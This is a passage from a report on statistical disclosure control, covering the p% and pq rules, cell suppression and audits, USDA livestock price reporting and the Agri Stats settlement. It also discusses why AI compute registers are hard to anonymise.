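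The smaller firms' total is 30 in both the North and the Islands. This is plenty in the Islands, because the largest firm there has only 30. The national total would pass at any value of *p* up to 111, and the North would fail at any value above 2.5, so only an extreme choice of *p* would change either result.

To apply the p% rule, the collector needs to know the two largest figures in a cell but not whose they are. It can therefore test unlinked returns, provided that each firm files only one. If the firms use secure multi-party computation, the collector sees no individual figures and can't run the test. The servers would have to run it on the hidden figures and release the total only if it passed. The Estonian servers could sort companies' figures without revealing whose they were, so a comparison like this should be feasible. The test has to be part of the original design, because an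 unsafe total can't be withdrawn once it is released.

### Allowing for what rivals already know

B is unlikely to know nothing about the smaller firms. The p% rule credits it with very little knowledge, namely that each firm has somewhere between nothing and twice its true figure. The pq rule lets the office assume more. It sets *q* to the accuracy, in percent, with which firms could estimate one another's figures before publication. If B can estimate the smaller firms' total to within *q* percent, it can subtract that estimate too, and its remaining error is at most *q* percent of their total. For this error to reach *p* percent of the largest figure, the office needs

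(*q*/100) × (*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂) ≥ (*p*/100) × *x*₁,

or, more simply, *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≥ (*p*/*q*) × *x*₁. When *q* is 100, this is the p% rule again.

Suppose that in the North, C and its 30 were replaced by three small firms with a total of 200, none holding more than B. The cell would pass the p% rule, because 200 is more than the 180 required. But if B could estimate the 200 to within 50 percent, it would know A's holding to within 100, or 8 percent. The pq rule with *q* = 50 would require 360 from the small firms, so the office would withhold the cell.

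This better describes an industry in which firms watch each other. Its weakness is that the office has to guess *q*, or how much A's rivals already know. A firm that has been studying its competitors closely has no reason to admit it.

### Why US guidance prefers p% to (n,k)

The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005, since replaced by the committee's online toolkit) accepts all these rules as mathematically sound but recommends the p% and pq rules. Its predecessor, *Recommended Practices* (1994), had already urged agencies to move towards them. One practical reason is that the p% rule specifies how uncertain an estimate must be, and the software that chooses secondary suppressions needs the same kind of number.

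The more important reason is that a single (n,k) rule can withhold one cell and publish another that exposes a firm at least as much. In the committee's example, two large companies report 100 each, 20 small ones report 1 each, and the office uses a (2,85) rule. A cell combining the 20 small companies with one large one totals 120. The top two supply 101 of that, or 84 percent, so the office publishes the total. A small company can then subtract its own 1 and put the large one at no more than 119. A cell containing all 22 companies totals 220. The top two supply 91 percent of that, so the office withholds the total. If the office had published it, either large company could have subtracted its own 100 and put the other at no more than 120. The p% test compares these overestimates directly, and by that test the withheld cell is slightly safer.

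A rule with *n* = 2 can also be too strict. sdcTools matches each value of *p* with the (2,k) rule that gives at least as much protection, using *k* = 10,000/(100 + *p*). For *p* = 10, *k* is about 90.9. For example, a cell might have a total of 110,000 and top contributions of 52,000 and 50,000. The second firm can subtract its own contribution from the total to estimate the largest at 60,000. This is 15.4 percent too high, so the cell passes the p% rule. But the top two firms supply 92.7 percent of the total, so the office would have to withhold it under the matching (2,k) rule. The results differ because the (2,k) rule compares the error with the whole total, whereas a firm presumably cares how close the estimate is to its own figure.

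Supporters of (n,k) rules reply that an office can choose a rule to suit the danger that worries it most. They would use (2,85) where close competitors share a cell and (1,75) where one firm is much larger than the rest, and so avoid the extra suppressions that a more consistent rule brings. The committee partly agrees. It says an agency may add an (n,k) rule to the p% rule if firms need more protection from close rivals, and that an agency using only (n,k) rules should use several rather than one. It calculates that a p% rule with *p* at 33.3 is roughly equivalent to (1,75) and (2,85) together.

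The choice of rule matters less than it may seem. *Safety Rules in Statistical Disclosure Control for Tabular Data* (Merola, 2018) shows that all of these rules can be written as limits on how accurately someone could estimate part of a total. Most of them would block publication of a total as lopsided as the North's, but the threshold rule and a loose single-firm rule such as (1,90) would have allowed it.

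### Keeping the value of p secret

The committee advises agencies to announce which kind of rule they use but never the value of *p*. Its example is a withheld cell whose true total is 100. The agency uses *p* = 20 and has chosen the other suppressions so that nobody can estimate the cell more closely than 20 percent either way. A reader can work out from the published row and column totals that the cell lies between 80 and 120. A reader who also knows that *p* is 20 can tell that the true total must be 100, and can then subtract it from other totals.

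Knowing *p* also helps a firm learn more from published cells. Suppose that the three small firms had 180 between them in the North, so that the regional total was 1,530 and only just passed. Without knowing *p*, B could subtract its own 150 and conclude that A had at most 1,380. If B knew that *p* was 15, it could reason that 1,380 must be at least 115 percent of A's holding, or the office would have withheld the cell. Dividing 1,380 by 1.15 gives 1,200, which is exactly what A has. B would know only that A had no more than 1,200, but this limit would be much tighter than the office intended.

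The Census Bureau uses the p% rule for its five-yearly Economic Census but does not publish *p*. This secrecy is mathematically sound but awkward to explain to eight suspicious firms. Each wants to know how well the office protects its data, yet each could also use *p* to help estimate its rivals' figures. An outside statistician, bound to secrecy, could check the value on the firms' behalf.

### Stopping readers from subtracting

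The collector has now decided to withhold the North. If it prints everything else, a reader can undo the decision in one line:

10,000 − 90 − 3,950 − 4,580 = 1,380.

It also has to withhold either the national total or a second region's figure. The national total is the figure the register most needs to provide, so the obvious choice is to withhold the Islands, which would hide only 90 from the public.

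Withholding both regions doesn't protect A enough, because a reader can still calculate that the two regions total 1,470. B has nothing in the Islands, so it can subtract its own 150 from that total and find that A has at most 1,320 in the North. That estimate is only 10 percent above A's true figure, and the collector wanted a margin of at least 15 percent.

It could have known this before trying. sdcTools gives a formula for how far a reader's upper limit on a withheld cell must lie above the true total:

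(*p*/100) × *x*₁ − (*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂).

For the North this is 180 − 30, or 150. The Islands can add only 90 to the uncertainty. A region with no chips would add nothing, so the committee tells agencies never to use a zero as a secondary suppression.

The East is the smallest region the collector can withhold along with the North to protect the North's figure. If both are withheld, a reader learns only that the two regions hold 5,330 chips together. The collector still has to apply the p% rule to this combined figure, because A and B have chips in both regions and know how many. A has 2,200 and B has 1,350, which leaves 1,780 for the smaller firms. The rule requires only 330, so the combined figure is safe.

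Combining two safe cells always gives a safe one under any of these rules, a property called subadditivity. The office therefore never needs to check a sum of cells that have passed. A combination of a safe cell and an unsafe one can still be unsafe, as the Islands show.

Two unsafe cells can be an even worse combination. If A were the only firm in the North and B the only firm in the East, withholding both cells would not hide the firms' figures from each other, because each could subtract its own from the combined 5,330. A third region would also have to be withheld, even though outsiders already couldn't separate the two figures.

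In a simple list of regions, withholding two cells reveals the same information as merging them. The collector could print "North and East: 5,330" and spare readers the subtraction. Merging is a form of coarsening, or publishing less detail. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the June order that bans random noise, makes coarsening the preferred method for the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. They may suppress cells only where the law forbids coarsening or where coarsening would badly damage the accuracy or usefulness of the statistics. Suppression is still common for business figures. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), suppression already protects most of the bureau's economic indicators, and the Quarterly Financial Report is going back to it.

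### Choosing and auditing the extra cells

The problem is harder when a table has columns as well as rows. If the register also divided each region's chips between training models and serving customers, a withheld cell would need at least one withheld companion in its row and another in its column. The row companion would then need a companion in its own column, and the column companion would need one in its own row, so the smallest pattern usually has four cells. Even four may not be enough. sdcTools gives this example.

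| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | withheld | withheld | 7 |
| Row 2 | withheld | withheld | 3 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 16 |

Without seeing any of the four withheld figures, a reader can work out that the one in the top left corner is between 3 and 6. The first column adds up to 9 and its bottom cell is 3, so the two withheld cells above it add up to 6, and the corner can be at most 6. The second row adds up to 3, so its first cell is at most 3, which leaves at least 3 for the corner. If the neighbouring cell in the top row belongs to a single company, that company can subtract its own figure from 7 and get the exact answer.

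An audit repeats this reasoning for every withheld cell. The auditor treats the table as a set of equations and uses linear programming to find the largest and smallest values each withheld cell could have. The pattern of withheld cells fails if those two limits are the same or too close together, or if either is too close to the true figure. The US Census Bureau and Statistics Canada have had software for this since the 1970s. The committee calls the audit a necessity wherever an agency suppresses cells, and warns that people who choose cells by hand leave some unprotected or withhold a figure in one table and print it in another.

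That last mistake is easy to make. If the collector had withheld the East in its regional table but mentioned the 3,950 in a separate report on electricity supply, it would have revealed the North's figure as well. Offices protect linked tables one at a time. When they withhold a cell in one table, they withhold it in every other table where it appears, then retest those tables, and repeat this until no more cells need to be withheld.

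Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Census Bureau on using noise, said in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* that people can often reverse-engineer suppression and coarsening, the two permitted methods. He was defending noise, which the government had just banned, but an attacker can indeed use the same linear programming that an office uses to audit a table. The office has the advantage of knowing the true figures, so it can check the table before publishing it.

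### What the public loses

Any pattern of withheld cells that passes the audit is acceptable, so the office can choose the one that takes the least information from readers, but it has to decide how to measure that loss. Withholding as few cells as possible tends to remove large ones, which readers usually want most, while minimizing the total value withheld tends to remove a great many small ones. Offices often compromise by minimizing the sum of the square roots or logarithms of the withheld values. Most programs also protect the sensitive cells one at a time without revisiting earlier choices, so they withhold more than they need to.

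sdcTools reports a test of two methods on tables of artificial business data in which a few contributions were very large. The figures below cover only the secondary suppressions.

| Size of table | Careful method: share of cells | Careful method: share of value | Rougher method: share of cells | Rougher method: share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 cells | 4% | 0.05% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 148,140 cells | 11% | 4% | 16% | 23% |

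The careful method breaks a big table into small ones and finds the best solution for each. In the larger table, it withheld about a sixth as much value as the rougher method did. An office that publishes detailed tables should therefore be prepared to pay for good software.

In the invented register, the collector had to withhold the figure for a region with 39.5 percent of the nation's computing power to protect one with 13.8 percent, leaving more than half of the total without a regional figure. Better software would not have helped, because with four regions there were only three candidates for the second withholding, and one was too small to use. National statistical offices do better because they have thousands of small cells they can withhold.

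### What the rules take for granted

The national total passed the p% rule with more than seven times the margin it needed, but that margin depends entirely on B not knowing what the six smaller firms hold. If B could estimate their combined 4,000 to within 10 percent, it would be off by at most 400 and would know A's holding to within 11 percent. An estimate accurate to 13.5 percent would be enough to bring B within 15 percent of A's holding, the limit the collector considers safe. B might get such an estimate from company accounts or a few well-informed salespeople.

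The p% rule in its usual form also assumes that reporters don't share what they know. The office can drop this assumption by subtracting the figures of a whole coalition, not just the second-largest firm's, before it compares the remainder with the largest firm's figure. If B and C pool their returns, the other firms still contribute 2,500 to the national total, and if D and E join them, the rest contribute 900. The total fails only when F joins too, because G and H have just 400 between them and the rule requires 540. Five competitors seem unlikely to collude, but sdcTools suggests a more likely way to get the same knowledge, through a financial adviser who works for several of the firms and has seen all their figures.

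Each test covers one cell in one table, so two tables that each pass can still reveal a firm's figure when compared. Suppose that the collector publishes the national total of 10,000 and later, at a researcher's request, a total for firms with fewer than 3 million H100-equivalents. The second total, which covers B to H, is 6,400. It passes easily, because the smaller firms contribute 2,500 and the rule requires only 360. But A is the only firm missing from the second total, so anyone can subtract 6,400 from 10,000 to get A's figure of 3,600. The same could happen without a special request if A filed its first return a quarter later than the other seven firms and they had bought no chips in the meantime.

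## What happened where a few firms dominate an industry

American meatpacking shows how these rules perform when the same few firms supply most of the figures. Since April 2001, large packers have had to tell the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) what they pay for animals, except during two lapses that began in 2004 and 2005. The department has to publish prices quickly without revealing any individual packer's figures, and it has tried two rules for doing so. A private company, Agri Stats, gathered similar information from meat processors and shared it only with them, which led to an antitrust case.

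### Livestock prices under the first rule

Farmers had asked for the law. During the 1990s packers bought more and more animals under private arrangements whose prices nobody published, and many farmers could no longer tell what a fair price was. USDA had long collected prices from packers who volunteered them. In 2000 it estimated that this system missed 35 to 40 percent of cattle transactions, 40 percent of lambs and 75 percent of pigs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Livestock Mandatory Reporting Act*, a 2019 briefing for Congress.

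The new law required a plant to report prices if it slaughtered at least 125,000 cattle, 100,000 pigs or 75,000 lambs a year. Cattle plants report twice a day and pig plants three times, and USDA publishes averages within an hour of receiving the figures. A packer that fails to report can be fined up to $10,000 for each violation.

Packers' returns carry their names, so packers are anonymous only to readers of the published reports, who include their rivals and the farmers who sell to them. Staff check the lamb returns against a list of expected plants and telephone a plant if a figure looks odd, according to USDA's *Live Lamb & Lamb Meat Reporting*. Auditors also compare a random sample of each packer's transactions with its records every six months. In the 2018 fiscal year they found 369 violations in 4,389 batches of animals or meat, and 270 of the violations were serious enough to affect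 a report's accuracy.

USDA initially used a guideline called 3/60, adopted at the request of the White House budget office. USDA could publish a figure only if at least three firms had contributed to it in that reporting period and no firm had supplied 60 percent or more of the volume. The guideline combines a threshold rule with what is nearly a (1,60) rule, and USDA applied it to every cell of every report.

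The difficulty was that a reporting period could be as short as four hours, and often only one or two packers had bought a given kind of animal in that time. According to USDA's *Livestock Mandatory Reporting* (2001), the department withheld 703 of its 2,376 scheduled daily reports on cattle and pigs, or about 30 percent, between 2 April and 14 June 2001. Many of the reports it did publish had lines missing. The Congressional Research Service's *Livestock Mandatory Price Reporting* (2001) gives a wider count, in which 894 of 3,740 daily reports and 46 of 230 weekly reports were withheld. The public had significantly less information about lamb than it had when reporting was voluntary.

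An unrelated mistake showed how much farmers depended on the reports. In May 2001 USDA discovered that its software had mixed ungraded cuts of beef into the average values of graded carcasses, which understated the value of the better grade by about 2 percent for nearly six weeks. Some contracts between packers and farmers tied the price of cattle directly to the published figures. A review team estimated that farmers lost between $15 million and $25 million, while the cattle farmers' association estimated up to $54 million. If USDA withholds a report, these contracts have no current price to use.

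### Judging sixty days instead of one morning

The same review team concluded that the confidentiality rule was undermining the purpose of the law, and recommended a test that covered more than one reporting period. The law required USDA to protect packers' identities but did not say how, so the department could change its rule without going back to Congress. In August 2001 it replaced 3/60 with 3/70/20, which has three conditions that all apply to the most recent 60 days.

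1. At least three firms must provide data at least 50 percent of the time.
2. No firm may provide more than 70 percent of the data for a report.
3. No firm may be the only one providing data more than 20 percent of the time.

The first condition ensures that a market has several regular buyers, and the second that none of them dominates it over the whole period. The third limits how often a published price is only what one firm paid. USDA counts only weekdays, so the 60 days cover about twelve weeks. In a daily report, a firm can be the only buyer on up to 12 of those days.

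An invented example shows how the new rule differs from the old one. Four packers, J, K, L and M, buy cattle in one region. The table shows how many cattle each bought in ten successive reporting periods, which represent the 60 days.

| Report | J | K | L | M | Result under 3/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 250 | 0 | Publish |
| 2 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 | Withhold: one packer |
| 3 | 200 | 0 | 300 | 200 | Publish |
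| 4 | 500 | 0 | 100 | 0 | Withhold: two packers |
| 5 | 0 | 250 | 200 | 250 | Publish |
| 6 | 150 | 100 | 0 | 500 | Withhold: M has 67% |
| 7 | 250 | 300 | 200 | 0 | Publish |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 450 | 0 | Withhold: one packer |
| 9 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 300 | Publish |
| 10 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 200 | Withhold: two packers |

The old rule blocks half of the reports, and the new one allows all ten. Every packer appears in at least five of them. K, the largest buyer, has only 27 percent of the 6,400 cattle, and no packer is alone more than once. (The wording of the first condition leaves it unclear whether the same three firms must each report half the time, or whether any three must appear in half the reports. These figures pass on either reading.)

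A farmer who reads the second report sees exactly what K paid but cannot tell from the report that K was the buyer. In the eighth report, the only buyer is L. USDA also conceals how many firms contributed, so the farmer does not know there was only one.

The change therefore depended on different firms buying at different times. In its first weeks of data, USDA had found that for most reports, the firms submitting figures varied at random, even when fewer than three submitted any. In most reports, no firm supplied a majority of the data. USDA calculated that the new rule would have withheld at most 47 of the same 2,376 reports (under 2 percent) instead of 703. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2019 that the rule had eliminated most of the gaps.

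### What packers gave up

The new rule protects packers less well from one another. In the tenth report, K and M were the only buyers. Suppose K paid $1,200 a head for its 300 cattle and M paid $1,250 for its 200. USDA would publish an average of $1,220 for 500 cattle. K can subtract its own $360,000 from the total of $610,000 and find that the other 200 cattle cost $250,000, or $1,250 each. K can't tell from the report whether one rival or several bought them, but it now has M's exact price. The old rule would have blocked this report, and so would the p% rule, which no cell with two reporters can pass.

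Packers disagreed about whether this mattered. The National Meat Association, which represented meat processors, wrote to the Secretary of Agriculture in July 2001 that small and medium-sized packers would become vulnerable to their competitors. It also argued that publishing a single firm's information against its will would violate the First Amendment. The American Meat Institute, another trade association, supported the change, as did the cattle farmers. USDA thought that hardly anyone except the buyer and the seller could know who had bought the animals, but it accepted that the risk would grow if the same firm were the only buyer for many days in a row. The third condition limits the number of such days but not their order, so a firm could be the only buyer for twelve days in a row and still be within the 20 percent limit.

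Another concern was that two packers could use the reports to fix prices. If they were the only buyers in a region, each could lower its bid and check the next report to see whether the other had followed. The Congressional Research Service mentions no case of anyone identifying a packer from a published report. That is mildly reassuring, though a rival that had done so would have had little reason to disclose it.

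USDA has also made its reports coarser so that it can publish more of them. It groups cattle and pig regions together, reports meat prices only for the whole country and uses rolling averages, according to USDA's *3/70/20 Confidentiality Guideline*. Critics had already pointed out in 2001 that rolling averages blend today's price with older ones. In 2008 the department created a separate category for cattle due for delivery in 15 to 30 days, but it could not publish the prices without breaking its guideline, so it merged them with those for earlier delivery. It began to publish the two separately in November 2017, after a study of delivery periods.

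### Lamb, where the rule still fails

The same rule has worked far less well for lamb. American lamb production fell by half between 2001 and 2017, leaving few firms in the business. In 2016 packers bought about 60 percent of lambs under formula arrangements, in which buyer and seller agree on how the price will be calculated later. USDA has published no separate figures for these purchases since March 2017, and that December it stopped producing the weekly report that contained them.

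Congress had already tried to bring in more reporters with a 2015 law that lowered the threshold for lamb packers from 75,000 animals a year to 35,000, and for importers from 2,500 tonnes of lamb meat to 1,000. The new thresholds came into force in 2016, but the formula prices still disappeared the following spring. Extra reporters do not help if they rarely make the kind of purchase that USDA needs to keep anonymous. The department's presentation on lamb reporting counts 24 plants and importers under the law, but only two firms were reporting formula purchases of live lambs.

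That last figure comes from Parcell and Tonsor (2017), in *Live Lamb and Lamb Products Confidentiality Study*, which USDA commissioned to find some way of publishing more. The two economists had access to the records of individual transactions from 2012 to March 2017. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

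The index is 1 if one firm has the whole market, and 0.5 if two firms have half each. Parcell and Tonsor treated 0.60 as roughly the point where a market fails the 3/70/20 rule. In a market of two firms, that is a split of 72 to 28. They then tested several ways of loosening or avoiding the rule.

| Change | What Parcell and Tonsor found |
|---|---|
| Relax the 3, the 70 or the 20 | Little gain, because three or fewer firms reported in many weeks and one firm often had over 70% |
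| Count plants instead of firms | Hardly any more reporters, and a greater risk of collusion |
| Merge the three lightest weight classes | At most one firm still reported in 74% of weeks |
| Merge two weeks of data | The index barely fell |
| Merge negotiated and formula purchases | Feasible, as long as enough firms kept reporting both kinds |

Before they were merged, the three lightest weight classes had at most one reporting firm in 97, 98 and 76 percent of weeks. The merged class did only slightly better than the best of the three. Counting plants did not help because a firm with several plants tends to buy the same way at all of them.

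USDA had already adopted the one straightforward option that seemed to work, a "comprehensive" price that combines both kinds of purchase. The comprehensive price followed the formula price fairly well over 15 years, but the two differed by more than $5 in 138 of 788 weeks. Parcell and Tonsor showed that using only formula purchases in those weeks would bring the series closer together. USDA would have to keep those weeks secret, because readers who knew them could tell which prices came from formula buyers alone. Parcell and Tonsor also suggested estimating a price from relationships in the previous two weeks, and advised against publishing the numbers behind the estimate, just as statistical offices keep their value of *p* secret.

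Parcell and Tonsor warned against releasing old figures freely, even though they found that a lamb price affects the market for no more than three weeks, apart from seasonal patterns. Their reason was that a firm's profit margin tends to stay much the same from year to year, so a rival that learned the margin from old data could use it to estimate the firm's current costs.

Reporting has since become worse. For the week ending 17 July 2026, USDA's *National Weekly Slaughter Sheep Review* (2026) gives no figures for negotiated purchases of slaughter lambs, and marks the previous week's as confidential too. It also omits the average weight and price of formula purchases. A year earlier, it reported negotiated purchases of 2,100 animals. In its reports on live sheep and lamb carcasses, USDA also requires that no firm account for more than 70 percent of any single line, even if the report as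 a whole has passed the 60-day test. The department has therefore partly gone back to testing individual figures in the thinnest market.

The rule has even affected what packers report. Some lamb sells at a premium because the seller can prove where it came from. USDA's *Operational Guidance on Lamb Source Verified Product Reporting* (2016) tells packers to leave this premium out of the carcass prices they submit, so it no longer reaches USDA or the public. There were too few sales of such lamb to publish separately, and including the premium would have prevented USDA from publishing its daily carcass reports.

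The whole reporting law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress extended it to 11 December in a stopgap spending bill (Congressional Record, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 September (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). The extension lasts ten weeks, compared with the five years that Congress granted in both 2010 and 2015. At the end of October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) still described full-year funding, another short extension or a mixture of the two as possible.

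### Agri Stats and its readers

Agri Stats, a company in Indiana, ran a private information exchange for chicken, pork and turkey processors. It took unpublished figures on prices, output and costs directly from their accounting systems, standardized them and returned them to the processors in detailed reports and meetings. Restaurants, grocery chains and other meat buyers could not get the reports. The exchange therefore hid processors' figures almost completely from their customers, but much less from their competitors.

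An exchange of this kind can help firms keep prices high without agreeing to. Suppose several chicken producers would all earn more if they all raised fewer birds. Each would be tempted to let the others cut back and then sell more itself at the higher price. Regular reports on one another's output let each producer see whether the others are holding back, and a producer that expands knows its rivals will notice.

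The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in September 2023, and six states later joined the suit. It alleged that the exchange had reduced competition and allowed processors to inflate their prices. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the department's antitrust division, called it a warning sign when companies hid information from the market but considered it "not too sensitive to share with their closest competitors". Agri Stats denied all the allegations. AP's *Trump administration settles meatpacking antitrust case* (2026) reports that its president, Eric Scholer, argued that the company had made the chicken industry more efficient and chicken cheaper. The exchange could make processors more efficient and still reduce competition, because plant managers can use a rival's costs to find waste while sales managers use its prices to avoid undercutting it.

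No court decided which effect was larger. The two sides proposed a settlement on 7 May 2026, days before the trial was due to begin, and Agri Stats admitted no wrongdoing. A federal court in Minnesota has since given its final approval, according to *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement* (Clough, 11 September 2026). In August, chicken consumers asked for final approval of their own settlement with the company in a separate class action, according to *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (Martin, 2026).

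The government's settlement is useful to a designer because it lists the kinds of detail that competitors may no longer receive. Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant* (2026) sets out its main terms:

- Agri Stats may give competing processors unpublished sales data only in aggregated form, such as quartiles, and subject to confidentiality restrictions.
- It may not reveal who contributed, how any contributor ranks, or how many took part in a given measure.
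- It may not report production, costs or labour for individual companies or plants.
- Its data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days if they reflect decisions about production.
- It must sell its reports to American meat buyers on reasonable terms.
- A monitor appointed by the court will supervise it for seven years.

A ranking can reveal a firm's identity even without names. If a chicken producer knows that a rival has just opened the most modern plant in the industry, and an unnamed plant suddenly ranks first for low costs, the producer can probably tell whose costs they are. The number of participants can also expose a firm's data, since a processor that knows an average covers only itself and one rival can work out the rival's figures, as K did with M's cattle. USDA withholds the number of participating packers.

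Aggregation may still not hide individual firms' figures when few firms contribute. Quartiles are the three values that divide the contributors into four equal groups, and the middle value is the median. If five firms contribute, the median is the third-largest figure, exactly as one firm reported it. Readers can see that figure without subtracting anything, although they would still have to work out which firm reported it.

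The data must be at least 45 days old, more than twice the three weeks for which Parcell and Tonsor thought a lamb price stayed relevant. Chicken and pork may differ, but the delay should make it harder to use the reports to follow a rival's current prices. It would do much less to hide costs if they are as stable as lamb packers' margins. The ban on reporting costs for individual companies and plants is therefore more important than the delay.

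Critics think the settlement leaves too much in place. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, said in Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'* that it failed to address the harm. EMI, an Agri Stats subsidiary that the government had also accused, may keep publishing its price reports much as before. Another antitrust lawyer, Basel Musharbash, objected that the settlement legalises price-fixing and merely lets giant retailers join in. The criticism is fair about access. A grocery chain that can buy the reports will bargain better, but the processors can still read them. Whether the processors can watch each other closely enough to keep prices up will depend on how well Agri Stats aggregates the figures, and the monitor will have to judge that from reports not yet published in their new form.

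### Why the rule suited cattle

USDA applied the same law and the same 3/70/20 rule to cattle and lamb. The firms buying cattle changed from one report to the next, so a price from a single firm could have come from any of several packers. Two firms made all the formula purchases of lamb, and the mix hardly changed from week to week, so USDA would find the same two firms in 60 days of purchases as in one. The longer test allowed USDA to publish cattle prices because the buyers already varied between reports, but it could not create that variation in the lamb market.

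It also helped that USDA was publishing prices rather than output or costs. Packers bidding for similar cattle on the same morning pay similar amounts, so a reader can learn little about a firm's size from a single price. Output and costs differ more between firms and change more slowly, so a competitor who knows the industry can recognise whose they are. Agri Stats circulated detailed output and cost data among the readers best able to use it.

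Before promising anything, a collector can find out which situation it is in. It needs two or three rounds of returns to check whether the largest reporter stays the same from one round to the next.

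## Why compute and capability registers are hard to anonymise

A register of AI computing power would resemble the lamb market more than the cattle market, because the same few companies hold most of the chips from one quarter to the next. Outsiders also already publish estimates of how many chips each company has. A register of capabilities has fewer numbers to protect, but so few firms work at the frontier that a short description can identify one of them.

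### Who holds the computing power

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

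Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by then. The five American companies therefore had about 14 million between them. Google had about 35 percent of that, close to A's 36 percent in the invented register.

Counting the chips that firms use gives different results from counting the chips they own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. A register of owners would leave out two of the most important AI developers, while a register covering both owners and renters would count many chips twice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of the chips that five leading developers used in December 2025, with ranges that Epoch AI thinks have a 90 percent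 chance of containing the true figure.

| Developer | Estimate, in thousands of H100-equivalents | 90% range | Range relative to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251 to 2,185 | −28% to +25% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008 to 2,549 | −36% to +61% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842 to 1,717 | −29% to +44% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606 to 1,638 | −39% to +64% |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551 to 700 | −10% to +14% |

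The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million. If they were exact, a collector using the p% rule with *p* = 15 could publish the total. The three smaller developers have 2.8 million between them, so if DeepMind subtracted its own figure from the total, it would overestimate OpenAI's by about 160 percent.

It is harder to say how many firms have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. It also claims that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs, which is difficult to believe. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power for research and development in 2025. If each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of that year could perform 10^26 operations in less than four days. The law firm Kilpatrick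 (2025) cites an Epoch AI projection of about ten models at or above the threshold by 2026, which would fit five to eight companies if some of them trained more than one. Once New York and Illinois publish their lists of registered developers, readers of a total should easily be able to work out whose figures it includes.

### How outsiders estimate a firm's chips

Much of the evidence comes from the companies' statements to investors. Nvidia said that its five largest customers accounted for a little over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the customers using financial analysts' estimates, then compares the results with each company's capital spending. Analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11 percent in 2024. If the share had stayed there in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking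 part of Meta's capital spending, even though AI was presumably driving that spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13 percent.

Some developers disclose a good deal about their own compute. OpenAI has said that its computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how to convert these figures into numbers of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia hardware on long contracts, so the chips it adds each year should resemble the mix that Nvidia sold that year. On this basis, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years.

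Local records also help, because a company that builds a data centre usually needs permits for the building and its backup generators. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes using permit data to track sites' computing power, electricity use and construction. Satellite images show when a building goes up and how much cooling equipment it has, which roughly indicates how much power the machines inside can draw. These methods work best for a company that builds and fills its own data centres. Epoch AI estimates the chips owned by xAI, now part of SpaceX, from the capacity of its sites, and SpaceXAI has by far the narrowest range in the table. But the large sites that Epoch AI follows still account for a minority of the world's AI computing power, according to its *AI Chip Owners*.

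Training runs also leave traces in public test results. Epoch AI looked for models trained with more than 10^25 operations by searching leaderboards for scores that matched or beat those of the weaker models it already knew to be above that level. Outsiders can use a good score to decide which developers to look at, though it doesn't prove that a run was large.

None of this shows how a company divides its chips among its departments. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use their chips for advertising and search, and Google rents many of its chips to other firms. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that these figures depend partly on guesswork. A register of chip ownership would collect figures that rivals already roughly know. A government would learn much more from a register of chip use, but firms would have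 more reason to fear a leak.

### Good estimates of the smaller firms

B needs to know the total of 4,000 held by C to H to within 10 percent to estimate A's holding to within about 11 percent. That may seem too much to expect, since SpaceXAI is the only developer in the table whose published range is close to that narrow.

B doesn't need to know each firm's holding that well, however, because some of its estimates will be too high and others too low. Suppose that its estimate for each of the six firms is typically wrong by 20 percent and that the errors are independent. The typical error in the sum is then

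0.2 × √(1,500² + 900² + 700² + 500² + 250² + 150²) ≈ 394,

which is just under 10 percent of 4,000. Six mediocre estimates can give B one good one.

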